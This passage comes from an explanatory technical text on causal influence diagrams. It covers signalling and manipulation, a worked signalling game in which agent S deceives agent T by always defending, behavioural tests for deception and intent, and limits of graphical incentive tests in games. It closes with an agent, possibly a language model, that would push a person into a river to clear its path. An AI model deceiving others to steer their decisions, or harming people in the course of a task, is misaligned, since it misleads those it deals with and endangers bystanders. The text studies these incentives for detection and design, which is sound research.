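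Bob still defects. Mishra and colleagues assume that Alice now picks at random, because she sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The expected total is then ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−4) = −4.5, which is worse than the −4 they would have had without the offer. The assumption about Alice is generous, because even in the game she believes in, cooperating never gives her a higher payoff than defecting and may leave her 3 worse off. A cautious Alice would therefore defect anyway.

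### Signalling and manipulation

An agent can affect another agent's decision in several ways, and each leaves a different pattern of arrows. Pfeffer and Gal (2007) called these "reasoning patterns". Two of them, in rough terms, are:

- Signalling, in which an agent's action gives another agent evidence about something it cares about but can't see. In the hiring game, the worker knows their own temperament, the firm sees the degree, and temperament affects the firm's utility.
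- Manipulation, in which an agent's action changes what another agent stands to gain, and so changes what that agent does. This requires an arrow or path from the first agent's action to the second agent's utility that doesn't pass through the second agent's decision.

The hiring game contains signalling but no manipulation, since a degree doesn't affect how much a worker is worth to the firm. If university also made people more productive, the diagram would gain an arrow from university to the firm's utility. A worker might then get a degree for either reason, so the game would no longer test signalling alone. PyCID has functions that search a diagram for these patterns, but a pattern of arrows, like the path test, shows only what is possible.

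An apparent signal may also have no influence. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example in which a country with strong or weak forces makes an explicit or a vague threat to an adversary. In one equilibrium, strong countries make explicit threats, weak ones make vague threats, and the adversary attacks only the weak. Countries that make explicit threats have an average utility of 1. If allies force every country to make explicit threats, the average falls to 0, because the adversary was responding to the country's strength.

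### An incentive to deceive

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a small signalling game to explain deception. Agent S is usually strong but occasionally weak, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. Agent T sees what S does, but not how strong it is, and decides whether to attack. S always defends in order to look strong, and T attacks only if S retreats. The honest policy for S would be to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

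The numbers below are invented to produce these policies. S is weak one time in ten. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S, −1 for attacking a strong one and 0 for not attacking. S's payoffs are:

| | Defends, no attack | Defends, attacked | Retreats, no attack | Retreats, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong S | 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Weak S | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

A strong S does better by defending, whatever T does. If T sees S defend, attacking would give T 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so it holds back. A weak S also defends, because it gets 1 by defending and 0 by retreating, since T would attack if S retreated.

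Roughly, S deceives T if it intentionally causes T to believe something false that S does not itself believe. The paper relies on earlier definitions of belief and intention that refer only to behaviour, so they can be applied without inspecting the agents' internals. T shows that it believes a weak S is strong by leaving it alone, as it would if it knew that S was strong.

The test for intention is the one Carey calls additive intent. S averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 by always defending, while honesty would average only 1.8 given T's policy. If T were never going to attack, honesty would average 2 and S would have no reason to pretend, so by this test S intends to prevent the attack.

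S always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend and still thinks there is a 10% chance that S is weak. This weakens the case for calling the behavior deception, because S conceals its weakness but doesn't make T any more confident that S is strong. To test whether an agent will create a false belief, rather than leave one in place, a designer needs a T that would attack without the signal.

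To find out which arrows the deception depends on, we can remove them one at a time, let both agents adapt, and work out what a weak S does.

| Arrow removed | T's policy | Weak S | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks if S retreats | Defends | Yes |
| S's action → T's action | Never attacks | Retreats | No |
| T's action → S's utility | Attacks if S retreats | Retreats | No |
| Strength → T's utility | Always attacks or never does | Retreats | No |
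| Strength → S's action | Never attacks | Defends | No |

The second and third rows break the path from S's action through T's action to S's utility, so S is no longer rewarded for preventing an attack. In the fourth row, the path remains, but T's observation of S is nonrequisite. T doesn't need evidence about S's strength and can ignore the observation, so S gains nothing by pretending.

The last row is the easiest to misread because a weak S defends every time, just as in the full game, but isn't hiding anything it knows. S no longer knows whether it is weak, and it defends because it is probably strong. Defending averages 1.9, while retreating would average −0.7 even without an attack. A researcher who counted only how often a weak S defended would report the same rate of "deception" in both versions.

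This game has the same diagram as the hiring game. By the same standard, a lazy worker deceives the firm in the equilibrium where everybody goes to university, but not in the one where nobody does. The diagram shows which arrows are necessary for deception, but whether deception occurs depends on the payoffs and the equilibrium.

### What researchers have proved for several decisions or agents

Everitt and colleagues state their completeness proof for the ICI test only for diagrams with one decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a graphical test for intention is sound and complete, but for SCIMs and not for games. Graphical results for larger problems exist mainly for other questions:

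| Question | Where a sound and complete graphical test exists |
|---|---|
| Does an agent's best policy depend on another mechanism? | Several agents, if each plays a best response |
| Could it help to observe a chance variable? | One agent with several decisions and sufficient recall |
| Does the diagram admit an ICI? | One agent with one decision |

Sufficient recall means that the agent's own policies don't depend on one another in a loop, so it can work out its decisions one at a time. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always meets this condition.

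Hammond and colleagues made it a priority to extend the incentive tests to games. No complete ICI test for games seems to have appeared since, though it would be easy to overlook one. Part of the difficulty is choosing what to prove, since a theorem could cover incentives that occur in every equilibrium or in at least one. Familiar facts about single agents can also fail in games. For example, extra information can be harmful in a game, though it never is for a single agent.

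The path test is still useful if the designer states its scope. If no directed path leads from an agent's decision through a variable to its utility, the agent has no ICI on that variable, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow. To also rule out influence through adaptation, the designer has to check the mechanised graph for other policies or learned components that would respond.

### When the agents don't know the diagram

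In the games so far, every agent knows the true diagram. Vonk and colleagues describe causal Bayesian games, which drop this assumption. The agents agree on a set of possible diagrams, but each has private beliefs about which one is true and about what the other agents believe. The definition excludes diagrams with direct causal paths between different agents' decisions, so it can't yet represent the hiring game or the deception game.

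Uncertainty about the diagram matters even with one agent. In the matched version of the barging environment, the short way is always open and each action carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that knows this takes the short way at once. Suppose instead that the agent assigns probability *b* to the person blocking the way, as in the original version. Barging first gives 9.8 in either case. Trying the short way first gives 9.9 if it is open and 0.8 if it is blocked, for an average of 9.9 − 9.1*b*.

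Barging is therefore the better choice whenever *b* is above about 0.011. An agent that puts the chance of being blocked at just over 1% will push the person into the river in both versions, even though its only reason is to clear the path. A reinforcement learning agent trained for a long time in one version would learn whether the way was open, but a language model that meets the environment only once, through a prompt, may not.
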